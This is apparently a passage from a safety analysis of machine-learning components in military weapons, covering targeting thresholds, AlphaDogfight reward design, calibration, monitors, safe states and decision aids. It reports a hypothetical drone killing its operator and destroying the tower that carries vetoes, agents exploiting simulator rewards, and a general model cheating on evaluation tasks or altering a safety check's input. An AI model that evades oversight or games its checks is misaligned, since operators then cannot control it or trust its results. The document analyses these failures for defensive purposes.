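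The hazard arises when someone sets the relative weights of different errors, often without recording the choice or realising they have made one. A common training formula penalises every kind of error equally, and a common decision rule outputs the most likely category. With two categories, this rule is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5, which gives attacking a hospital the same weight as missing a launcher. With ten categories, the system can output "launcher" at a probability just above 0.1. Kroll and Berzins observe that developers may set a threshold at the value that optimises their objective, and that the risk of a mishap can depend on that threshold.

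An analyst can work backwards from the threshold *t* in the software to the ratio of costs it implies:

C_wrong / C_missed = t / (1 − t)

An engagement threshold of 0.8 implies that a wrong engagement is 4 times as bad as a missed target. A threshold of 0.9 implies 9 times, and 0.999 implies 999 times. The analyst can then ask the officers responsible for targeting whether they accept that ratio. They may reasonably want different ratios for different situations, since missing a launcher that is about to fire on a city is worse than missing an empty one. A low threshold can sometimes be the cautious choice. If a ship's defences ignore a real incoming missile, the crew may die, and if that is nine times as bad as a wrong engagement, the threshold should be 0.1.

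The formula also leaves out the option of referring the case to a person. Suppose wrongly engaging has a loss of 99, wrongly holding fire has a loss of 1, and referring the case to a crew who will decide correctly has a loss of 0.2 because of the delay. Holding fire then has the lowest expected loss below *p* = 0.2, engaging has the lowest above about 0.998, and the software should refer everything in between. A programme that considers only engaging and holding fire will never calculate this middle range.

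### Labels that record a substitute

A training label can be accurate and still record the wrong quantity. No sensor measures whether an object is a valid military target, so a team may use a proxy that it can look up, such as whether analysts once nominated the object for attack. If 90% of nominated objects were valid targets, a component that reproduces the nominations perfectly will score 100% in testing, although one in ten of the objects it picks is not a valid target. More data of the same kind will not expose the problem, because the test labels also record nominations.

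Kroll and Berzins describe a civilian program that estimated how likely arrested people were to offend again. Its data recorded arrests instead of crimes, and because arrest rates differed between racial groups, Black people received higher risk scores on average. They also discuss programs that send police to areas with many reported crimes. Police report crimes where they patrol, so the next set of data contains even more reports from the same areas.

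A planner for surveillance drones could develop the same fault. If it sends drones mainly to places where earlier flights detected launchers, it will gather little evidence from other areas, and they will look empty. The usual remedy is to send some flights to places that the planner rates as unpromising, which uses some flying time. A responsible commander could not apply this remedy to strikes, because it would mean attacking unpromising targets to improve the data.

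### What the AlphaDogfight agents learned

Air combat provides the best public record of the behaviour that training rewards can produce. In August 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, attributes the agent's success to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front.

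The simulator's scoring favoured such attacks. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules and their own agent for Lockheed Martin, which came second. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

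(3,000 − d) / 2,500

This is 0.04 at 2,900 feet and 1 at 500 feet, so an agent gained most by closing to 500 feet. At that distance, two fighters approaching head-on at a combined 1,500 feet per second would be a third of a second from collision. Pope and colleagues list two ways to lose, taking too much damage and flying below 1,000 feet, but do not list collision.

Human pilots in training must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not fire from angles greater than 135 degrees. The simulator did not include these rules. *DARPA*, Aviation Week's article on the final, quotes the programme's manager as saying that both aircraft "were violating routinely" the limits. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, reported that the winning agent came within 100 feet of a collision.

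Whether this was a fault depends on the mission. The limits are training rules, and the defeated pilot said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such shots at a real enemy. But keeping a distance can also matter in war. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a pilot who destroys an enemy at close range may fly into the debris and lose their own aircraft. The simulated fights ended as soon as one aircraft had no health left, so the agents could not learn about debris.

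An untrained agent rarely points its aircraft's nose accurately enough to do damage, so it may never receive a reward to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues warn that this tends to encourage unintended behaviour, and they preferred to train their own agents on gradually harder tasks.

Lockheed Martin's agent illustrates how much a single term can matter. It switched between three separately trained policies, a policy being a rule that picks an action for each situation. One policy earned more for pointing at the opponent from behind than from in front, and it learned to pursue. The other two had a different term in its place:

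−(θ / 180)^(4/9)

Here θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and its opponent. The term has the same value whether the aircraft is behind the opponent or in front of it, and these two policies learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

Only the pursuing policy was penalised for flying too close, and the penalty was meant to prevent overshooting. As printed, the penalty formula applies beyond 800 feet and almost vanishes at shorter distances, the reverse of what Pope and colleagues describe. This is probably a misprint in the paper, but a reviewer could easily miss the same error in a working reward unless they calculated its value at several distances. As a check, the team had experts, including a former pilot, watch a few recorded fights, and the designers then adjusted the rewards. A rare dangerous manoeuvre is unlikely to appear in so few recordings.

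Training removed one dangerous behaviour once designers concentrated on it. In earlier trials, Heron's agents flew below the minimum altitude almost half the time when on the defensive. The company made fixing this its priority for the final. In the last fight, the human pilot went down to the minimum altitude, apparently to exploit the old weakness, but the agent stayed above the minimum.

### Penalties, limits and the X-62A flights

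Penalising an action in training does not guarantee that a system will avoid it. A shot that breaks the rules but earns 100 points and incurs a 50-point penalty still gains 50, so training will favour it. In tests by Pope and colleagues, an early version of their agent lost seven of 300 fights by flying too low, although its training had penalised low flight. The version they entered in the final lost none that way, but a later one, also trained with the penalty, lost three. They applied the penalty when training the agent to choose between policies, as well as when training the policies themselves, because switching could bring the aircraft too low even when each policy had learned to avoid it.

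The discount factor γ also affects safety. Pope and colleagues set it at 0.99 per step, and their three policies took 50 steps per second, so a penalty five seconds away counted about 8% as much as an immediate one (0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). A diving aircraft can pass the point of recovery several seconds before it hits the ground, so the choice of γ may determine how strongly training discourages the dive.

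If the training objective omits the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire, training does not reward the system for following them. If the objective includes them as a penalty, someone has to decide how many points to deduct for an unlawful attack. For rules that must never be broken, it is better to block the prohibited action outright.

DARPA's next trials used a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Defense News (2024) reports that developers had not yet trained the simulated agents to follow safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, with a safety pilot aboard who could take over (DARPA, 2023). In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. The pilots and engineers began with defensive manoeuvres and later allowed nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet, according to the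 Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

Public accounts mention safety rules at several levels. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2024) reports that the agents' training simulations covered rules of engagement. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team wrote safety algorithms for the agents and sometimes revised flight software within a day. The aircraft also had a safety trip system. It is unclear how much each contributed.

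DARPA says the AI broke none of the training rules, as reported in Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. This is encouraging, but even if identical software had made all 21 test flights without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 13% per flight. The software was not identical, because the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during those flights. Officials have not disclosed who won the dogfights, so outsiders cannot tell whether following the rules made the agents less effective. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries.

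A safety filter can enforce limits regardless of the reward used in training. It predicts where a backup manoeuvre would take the aircraft and alters any command that would leave no safe way out. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested such a filter around a reward-trained controller in a simulation of the X-62A. Once the filter was tuned, the aircraft stayed within its limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a filter on the real aircraft passed all 14 of its test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately challenged the limits. Those flights had a human at the controls, so they show that the filter works in the air but not how well it works with a learned agent.

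Kroll and Berzins support this kind of arrangement because learning from rewards does not by itself give any meaningful guarantee of safety. But a filter can only enforce limits on things the aircraft can measure, such as altitude and distance. A filter to prevent attacks on hospitals would need an accurate map or a recogniser, and the recogniser could make the same mistake as before.

### Routes that exploit errors in a simulator

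A planner that chooses the route with the best simulated result tends to choose one that the simulator overrates. Suppose an aircraft has an 80% chance of surviving on each of 1,000 routes, and the simulator's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest estimate will typically be about 96%. If the planner compared only ten routes, the highest estimate would typically be about 88%. Comparing more routes therefore makes the forecast more misleading, while the real chance of survival remains 80%.

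Systematic errors in the simulator can be worse. If its map lacks an enemy radar, routes past that radar look unusually safe, and the planner will favour them. The commander sees a high survival figure and sends the aircraft within the radar's range. The chosen route may also meet the stated goal but be impossible for a crew to fly.

The AlphaDogfight agents depended on their simulator in a similar way. They received the exact position and motion of both aircraft, without sensor noise, and Aviation Week reports that this let the winner exploit its fine control when aiming. Pope and colleagues found that the same agent could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose it on another. The processors' outputs differed by about a millionth, and these differences built up as the agent made 50 decisions a second. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places.

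Flight tests can reveal such dependence. A programme can also score the chosen route again in a second simulator, provided different people built it from different maps. If both simulators omit the same radar, their agreement is weak evidence that the score is right.

### The simulated drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a story that he later said was a thought experiment from outside the military. In it, a simulated drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. When its operator vetoed some attacks, the drone killed the operator. After training penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes. Many news outlets reported the story as a real simulation. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the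 Air Force had never run such an experiment.

The story can therefore show only that a particular reward would favour this behaviour, not that any drone has behaved this way or how likely one is to do so. Suppose each of ten missile sites is worth 10 points and the operator vetoes attacks on three of them. A drone that obeys earns 70 points. One that first kills the operator earns 100, minus any penalty for the killing. With a penalty of 20, it would still earn more than by obeying. With a penalty of 40, it would earn less, but the penalty would not deter it from attacking the tower.

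A better reward would give points only for attacks that the operator had explicitly approved, so the drone would gain nothing by cutting the link. Training could produce the behaviour in the story only if the simulator represented the operator and the tower as things the drone could destroy, and the drone tried attacking them. Many simulators would include neither. An analyst can use the story as a reason to check whether a reward gives points for unapproved attacks, but should not cite it as an incident.

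### Gaming the score in general AI models

There is evidence of gaming by general-purpose AI models. METR, an American organisation that evaluates such models, estimates their "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 it reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating, meaning attempts in which the model reached a passing score by means the task did not allow. The estimate is higher if those attempts count as successes than if they count as failures, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

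This result does not apply directly to a missile's recogniser. GPT-5.6 Sol can write and run programs, which gives it many ways to pass a test without doing the task. The recogniser only outputs a category and a score for each image, and it cannot alter its own test. Training can still produce a shortcut, such as detecting concrete instead of launchers, but that fault comes from the training images and needs different checks. A dogfighting agent is somewhat closer to METR's case because it can try many sequences of actions in a flawed simulator and keep whichever receives the most reward.

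The finding applies most directly to a decision aid built on a general-purpose model that can run code or edit files. If such an aid must produce a plan that passes an automatic safety check, it might alter the check's input file instead of the plan. Developers should keep the check and its inputs where the aid cannot change them, and have people read a sample of the passing attempts as well as the failures.

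## Failure to recognise an error and recover from it

Reviews will miss some faults in the data and the objective, and the weapon will enter service with them. Such a fault can kill people if the error it causes is not noticed and handled in time. Suppose the missile's recogniser outputs "launcher" for a hospital tower. A monitor or a person must notice that something is wrong, and someone or something must decide what to do. Before it hits the tower, the missile must then reach a *safe state*, a condition its designers chose for it to enter when it should not continue.

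Recognising an error and recovering from it takes time. Suppose the missile flies at 250 metres per second and picks the tower from 3 kilometres away, which leaves 12 seconds before impact. The monitor needs two seconds of images before it raises an alarm, the radio link takes a second in each direction, and the crew spend ten seconds studying the picture and deciding. The abort command arrives two seconds after impact, even though the monitor, the link and the crew all worked as intended. The designers could have the missile pick its target from further away. They could also make it abort unless the crew confirm the target in time.

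The probabilities of success at each step of recovering from an error multiply. If the monitor notices 90% of errors, the crew decide correctly in 80% of those cases, and 90% of their abort commands arrive in time, about 65% of errors are stopped (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). A programme that reports only the monitor's 90% therefore overstates its protection.

### Confidence scores and the 2021 Air Force test

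The simplest warning of an error would be a low confidence score from the recogniser itself. This works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the outputs with a confidence of 90% are right, and likewise at every other level. The earlier engagement threshold also assumes calibration, because it compares a probability with a ratio of losses.

The assumption appears to have failed badly in a US Air Force test. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article of December 2021, reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Testers first gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. They then switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said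 the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. He blamed the training data.

The only public evidence for these figures is one general's spoken summary. Military Times later repeated them as results "in real conditions", but Simpson had described an experimental program and a change of sensor. His remarks do not give the number of images or make clear whether the program's average confidence was 90% or it was highly confident about 90% of its outputs. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account does not show which change caused the errors.

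On the first reading, the error would overturn a decision to fire. Under the earlier formula, a probability of 0.9 justifies attacking if a wrong attack is less than nine times as bad as a missed target. A probability of 0.25 justifies it only if a wrong attack is less than a third as bad as a missed target.

Engineers measure miscalibration by sorting test outputs into groups of similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary, the expected calibration error, is

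(n₁/N) × |a₁ − c₁| + (n₂/N) × |a₂ − c₂| + …

Here *n₁* is the number of outputs in the first group, *N* is the total, *a₁* is the group's accuracy and *c₁* its average confidence. A low value can still hide a dangerous condition. Suppose 900 images are clear and 100 are dusty, and every output has a confidence of 90%. The recogniser is right on 95% of the clear images and 45% of the dusty ones:

(900 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.45) / 1,000 = 90%

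The expected calibration error is zero. If the force then moves to a desert where every image is dusty, the display will still show 90% confidence even though the recogniser is wrong more than half the time.

Engineers can correct overconfidence after training. With two categories, a recogniser typically computes a score *z* and converts it to a confidence of

1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

where *T* starts at 1. A score of 4 gives a confidence of 98%, and raising *T* to 2 lowers this to 88%. The engineers choose the value of *T* that makes confidence match accuracy on held-out images. In the example above, no single value could suit both clear and dusty images, because the recogniser gives them the same confidence and they need different corrections.

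Once the weapon is in service, its owners may be unable to tell when the correction has gone out of date. Kroll and Berzins point out that developers rarely have continuing access to correct answers from the field. Many commercial systems rely on large numbers of people to label data from live use, and the cost gives companies a reason to cut back. The owners of a targeting system may have to wait for someone to inspect what it hit. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis program, was roughly 60% accurate, and less than 30% accurate in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were 84% accurate overall. These figures do not show whether Maven's confidence fell with its accuracy, which its users would need to know.

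### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A recogniser's confidence may be wrong in the very conditions that matter, so designers can add an *unfamiliar-input monitor*, which checks inputs during use and flags those unlike the training data. In 2021 Berzins and colleagues still listed as an open research question how to provide early warning of conditions that the design or training data cover poorly. There are several ways to build such a monitor, and each misses some kinds of unfamiliar input.

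Some monitors flag any output with low confidence. This catches objects that look like a mixture of two categories, but it may miss objects that look like nothing in the training set. Suppose the recogniser's score *z* rises with the height of a bright vertical edge. An ordinary launcher has a score of 2 and a confidence of 88% (with *T* = 1). A factory chimney twice as tall could have a score of 4 and a confidence of 98%, despite being less like the training examples, because the recogniser was trained to separate launchers from the other objects in its images, not to measure how unusual an object is.

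Other monitors measure how far an image lies from the training images. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because a slight change in lighting alters all of them, so engineers usually compare the features that the recogniser computes from the image. But training may have discarded the information that matters. If rows of windows weren't needed to tell launchers from the other objects in the training set, the features may not record windows, and those computed for a hospital tower could closely match those of launchers.

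Engineers can also train several recognisers and set an alarm to sound when the recognisers disagree. Random differences between them will produce disagreement on many hard images. But if the training photographs all showed launchers on concrete, the recognisers may all have learned to rely on the concrete to identify them. They will then all mistake the hospital's helicopter pad for a launcher, and the alarm will not sound.

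The most dependable monitors check quantities that the recogniser does not compute. Software can compare altitude, position, date, camera temperature or viewing angle with the values in the training set, as Shaya proposed for radar angles. A check on viewing angle would have flagged the change to a near-vertical view in the Air Force test if the program had received the sensor's angle. However, it cannot flag a new type of vehicle seen from a familiar angle.

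A monitor's test result also depends on which inputs its developers chose as "unfamiliar". If they trained it on launchers and tested it with photographs of cats, a 90% detection rate is a poor guide to its performance on a launcher with a different camouflage net. Reviewers should ask for separate results on new places, weather, sensors and objects, and for people outside the development team to choose some test inputs. Defending against an enemy who can craft inputs to look familiar requires other measures.

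### How false alarms wear down an operator

Even a monitor with good test results can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 inputs reach a recogniser during a watch and 100 of them are unfamiliar. The monitor catches 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

right alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

The monitor flags 90 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and misses the other 10. It also raises 495 false alarms, so about 85% of the 585 alarms the operator sees are false. This share is so high because familiar inputs outnumber unfamiliar ones by 99 to 1.

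Over a 12-hour watch this is about 49 alarms an hour, and checking each one for 30 seconds would take the operator nearly five hours. The operator will also learn that alarms are usually false. If they then check only one alarm in five, more or less at random, they will look at 18 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, even though the monitor's specified detection rate is 90%.

A real case had almost the same alarm rate. In 2009 a Washington Metro train hit a stopped train, killing nine people and injuring more than 80. Kroll and Berzins write that dispatchers had already received an alarm about a faulty track circuit at that spot, which prevented the automatic control from detecting a train there. But dispatchers received about 8,000 such alarms a week, or roughly 48 an hour, and did not treat them as unusual. The control system did not use machine learning. Its monitor detected the fault, but recovery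 failed because nobody acted on the alarm.

A less sensitive monitor may therefore protect people better. If a higher threshold lowers the detection rate to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, the operator sees about 110 alarms, and more than half are correct. An operator who checks them all will look at 60 unfamiliar inputs instead of 18. The comparison depends on how the operator responds to alarms, so a programme has to measure those responses with real crews on full-length watches and cannot choose the threshold from the monitor's test scores alone.

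Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting errors. Suppose the recogniser is wrong on 40 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and on 198 (2%) of the familiar ones. The original monitor would flag about 36 of the errors on unfamiliar inputs. If its false alarms are unrelated to errors, it would also flag about 10 of those on familiar inputs. It would catch 46 of 238 errors in total, or 19%. Other controls would have to catch the rest, nearly all of which are on familiar inputs.

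The alarm rate can show that conditions have changed. If the force moves to a region where half the inputs are unfamiliar, the same monitor will raise about 4,750 alarms per 10,000 inputs instead of 585, and 95% of them will be correct. No operator could examine that many, but a rule that withdraws the recogniser from use when the alarm rate doubles would respond to the change long before anyone had judged the individual images.

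### Handing control to a person

Many systems pass control to a human when they recognise a condition they cannot handle. Berzins and colleagues unexpectedly found that a major cause of accidents with automatic control systems, such as autopilots in aircraft and cars, was that this "safety driver" did not know what was happening when they took over. Their students then found Navy examples and noticed that safety drivers also lose their manual skills because they seldom steer.

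Kroll and Berzins explain that good automation tends to have this effect because it leaves fewer people responsible for more of what a system does, while each knows less about its current state. The work is tiring because it is monotonous. A guard who watches camera feeds no longer has to walk the perimeter, but after many quiet hours may come to assume that nothing is happening.

Improving the automation can make the loss of skill worse. Suppose an operator supervises a vehicle for 250 hours a year. If the vehicle hands over control once every 10 hours, the operator gets 25 chances a year to practise. If engineers improve it until it hands over once every 500 hours, the operator gets one chance every two years, and that chance comes during a real emergency. The improved vehicle may well be safer overall, since it has far fewer emergencies, but an analyst should not assume that the operator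 will handle each one as well as before.

*Mode confusion* arises when people are mistaken about what state a system is in or what it will do next. Kroll and Berzins describe two cases, both with conventional automation. In 2009 an airspeed sensor on Air France Flight 447 failed over the Atlantic. The failure was survivable, but the autopilot disengaged and the flight controls switched to a mode in which software no longer limited how steeply the wing met the air. One pilot read out the mode change and the other acknowledged it. The pilot flying then pulled the nose up, which suited the normal mode, and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles and resumed when the nose dropped, so lowering the nose, the correct action, seemed to cause the problem. The pilots knew the name of the mode but did not act on what it meant. A missile crew shown the message "monitor degraded"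 could be in the same position.

In the second case, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a chemical tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The bridge crew wanted to slow down, but had not realised that the ship's two propellers were on separate throttles. Slowing only one put the ship into a turn. The crew were then unsure which console was in control.

Berzins and colleagues recommend three remedies for the handover problem:

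- Safety drivers should practise emergency recovery while they supervise the system in routine conditions.
- This training should cover a variety of failures.
- Designers should make the system give an early warning when it detects unusual conditions, so that the crew can concentrate on the situation and bring the most experienced pilot to the controls before it becomes a crisis.

The first two address fading skill directly, but a crew flying a simulated failure during live operations may miss a real one or mistake it for part of the drill. Varied training matters because a crew who have practised only one failure may apply its remedy to every failure. In the missile example, the crew could practise with an iced camera window, a lost link and a wrong target reported with high confidence. The last is useful practice because it produces no alarm.

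Early warning is only as reliable as the monitors described above, and it adds alarms. All three remedies help only once a person has reason to step in. The accidents behind the finding involved systems that had detected their own difficulty, whereas the recogniser in the Air Force test would have had no trigger for a handover at a confidence of 90%. The project's summary reports no measured reduction in accidents from the remedies.

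Designers disagree about how much a better interface can help. Kroll and Berzins cite one view that timely feedback can prevent complacency, and another that dividing tasks between humans and machines must fail because automation changes the nature of the human's work. They take a position between the two, and add that training and experience can reduce mode confusion but not complacency. This seems right for a missile crew, because training can teach them what each mode does but not how to stay alert through months when nothing happens.

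These human limits may soon matter more. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes an expected move, set out in revised American targeting doctrine, from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But if the doctrine is carried out as written, more operators will, like guards, have to wait for something to go wrong. Decision aids carry the opposite danger, that people follow a recommendation too readily.

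### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot was automated but did not use machine learning. Its software classified objects on the radar by rules that engineers had written.

On 23 March, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules for this category covered many such missiles from around the world, and the inquiry considered them too broad for the threat from Iraq. The crew also lacked information that could have corrected the error. The battery received no reply from the Tornado's identification transponder, and the crew had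 little access to the wider air picture because the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived.

The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Holding fire was therefore the safe state, but to the crew it would have looked like waiting for a missile to hit them. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

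The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks. But in the Iraq war, the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties, while Iraq launched few missiles. With that many friendly flights, even a rare software error could happen several times. If Patriot radars observed friendly aircraft three million times and the software made one dangerous mistake per million observations, the expected number of such mistakes would be about three.

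The error would have been harder to investigate and correct if Patriot had used a learned classifier. Investigators could read Patriot's rules, see that they were too broad and recommend tighter ones. Kroll and Berzins note that developers cannot correct a learned system's failures one by one, as they might in conventional software. Developers could retrain the classifier on tracks of descending Tornados, but they would then have to test everything else again, because retraining can change its output for other aircraft and for real missiles. The missing transponder reply, the missing communications and the crew's training did not depend on how the software classified its tracks, so an analyst can look for those weaknesses in a learned system with existing methods.

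### Safe states for different systems

A system needs a safe state to enter when a crew or a monitor stops it. Cutting the power usually makes a factory machine safe, but many military systems have no equally simple option.

| System | Possible safe states | How they can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon in flight | Divert to an empty area, disarm the warhead, self-destruct | Debris or an unexploded warhead lands among people |
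| Ground vehicle | Lock the weapon and stop | The vehicle blocks a road or convoy, or the enemy captures it |
| Vessel | Slow down, hold position, turn to open water | The vessel drifts into a shipping lane or onto rocks |
| Swarm | Stop attacking, then return or land | Members collide, or some stop while others continue |

A weapon in flight must come down somewhere. If the missile had already begun its dive, disarming the warhead would spare most of the hospital, but the airframe and its fuel would still hit the building. Diverting earlier is better if the missile has enough fuel and height to reach an empty area. People should choose that area before launch, because the missile should not identify empty ground with a recogniser that has just failed. The right safe state therefore changes during the flight, and designers have to specify when to switch from one to another.

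A ground vehicle is the easiest case because it can stop within seconds, but where it stops matters. A vehicle that halts on a railway crossing or in the only cleared lane through a minefield endangers whoever comes next, and one that halts under fire may get its passengers killed. Designers can treat movement and firing separately. A vehicle whose target recogniser has failed can lock its gun and drive to a safe place. If its steering fails instead, it may have to stop, but its crew may still be able to defend it.

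A vessel cannot brake like a vehicle, and a rudder loses much of its effect at low speed. A stopped vessel drifts with wind and current unless it has power to hold its position or is in water shallow enough to anchor. The *McCain*'s crew were trying to slow down when they lost control. For an uncrewed vessel near other traffic, keeping a steady course and signalling that something is wrong may be safer at first than stopping, because other ships can then predict where it will go.

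The designers of a swarm must decide whether one member's alarm should stop all of them. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1% chance of a false alarm during a mission. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%, so stopping the swarm at any alarm would needlessly end most missions. If each drone decides alone, one may withdraw from a hospital misidentified as a target while 99 others with the same recogniser attack it. Requiring five alarms would reduce needless stops to about one mission in 300, and a problem that affects many drones, such as dust, would probably still set off enough alarms to stop the swarm. But the drones can count alarms only while they can communicate, so designers also need a rule for a drone that loses contact. If that rule sends drones back along a common route, dozens could reach the same point at the same time.

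Stopping is most dangerous for systems that protect people. If a ship's defences shut down whenever their inputs look unfamiliar, they may do so during an attack by a new type of missile. Such a system might instead fall back to a simpler mode with written rules, or to a crew already at the controls. A hazard analysis should rate the safe state like any other behaviour of the system, including whom it could hurt.

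### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It requires testing, training and doctrine to provide sufficient confidence that these weapons will complete engagements within a time frame, an area and other relevant constraints consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A system that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

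The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive had the same two options but mentioned only the timeframe. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that the new text adds geographic limits and allows for other kinds. He also notes that it softens the standard, because the earlier measures had to "ensure" this behaviour and the later ones only "provide sufficient confidence" in it. The softer standard is at least achievable for a learned component, since no finite set of tests could ensure its behaviour on every input. The directive sets no numerical threshold for sufficient confidence.

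The 2023 text may be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which puts the deadline at 3 September. Programmes should check whether the Department has issued a replacement before relying on the 2023 wording.

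The requirement to stop or ask is easiest to apply to limits that a weapon can measure. A missile can compare its position with a permitted area and its clock with a deadline, and abort if it leaves the area or passes the deadline. It cannot directly measure whether the tower ahead is the target its commander intended. If the recogniser labels the tower "launcher" with high confidence and no monitor flags an error, nothing in the software indicates that the engagement is going wrong, so the requirement is never triggered. In the Air Force test, any such trigger would have had to come from a separate check on the sensor.

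This clause of the directive does not specify what the weapon should do while it waits for the operator's answer. A missile can comply by circling until the answer arrives, as long as it has fuel. One that is already diving has to abort if it cannot wait. Designers also have to decide what happens if the link fails. Under the wording, the default should be to stop, since continuing requires input that has not arrived. The directive exempts some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from approval by senior officials, but not from this requirement.

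The directive also requires the armed services to set up monitoring that identifies when a change in the design or operating environment calls for new tests. This could catch a slow loss of accuracy that no single alarm reveals. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked 10 officials about 10 of the military's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the question concerned separate Pentagon guidelines that cover more than weapons. Still, monitoring after deployment needs people to review the results, as well as sensors and data links, which are cheaper to include in the design than to add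 to a missile already in storage.

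## Hazards of mission planners and decision aids

A decision aid only gives advice, so its mistakes hurt nobody until someone acts on them, whereas a recogniser inside a missile can kill people without anyone agreeing to its output. A hazard of a decision aid therefore includes the person using it. One such hazard is that a commander is about to approve an attack because of bad advice and no later step will reveal the mistake.

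Decision aids have existed since the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes newer ones that combine several learned components. One may recognise vehicles in images, another may search intercepted messages, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) may draft the briefing. Wood and colleagues want critics to name the kind of system they mean, because an objection to one kind often does not apply to another. This advice is also useful to hazard analysts, since each component can fail in its own way and pass its errors to the next.

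### From a satellite image to a strike order

Suppose the headquarters that picks targets for the missile uses such an aid.

1. At 06:00 a satellite photographs a valley. A recogniser labels an object beside a long building "launcher", with a confidence of 70%.
2. The target database has a field for the type of object but none for confidence, so the entry reads "launcher".
3. The aid looks up the building in a second database, which lists it as a barracks. It has been a clinic for four years.
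4. The aid ranks targets by military importance and puts this one third out of 40. The age of the photograph does not affect the ranking.
5. The aid pairs the target with a missile, a launch position and a route.
6. A language model drafts the briefing. It describes a mobile launcher beside a barracks, with no civilian buildings within 300 metres.
7. At noon the commander, who has two minutes for each target, approves the attack. The staff send the coordinates and launch time to a ship.

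Most of these steps worked as designed, but the commander made the decision without seeing the 70%, the time of the photograph or any sign that the building had changed. If mobile launchers stay in one place for six hours on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment, the chance that one is still there after *t* hours is e^(−t/6), which is 37% at noon. Multiplying this by the recogniser's 70% gives about a 26% chance that a launcher is there, even if that confidence is well calibrated. Under the earlier threshold formula, an attack at that probability makes sense only if a wrong attack is no more than about a third as bad as a missed target.

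Designers could store the confidence and date with every entry and show both wherever the commander approves an attack. They could also stop the aid from ranking a mobile target whose latest image is more than two hours old. Neither control would reveal the clinic, so someone still has to compare the building's record with recent evidence.

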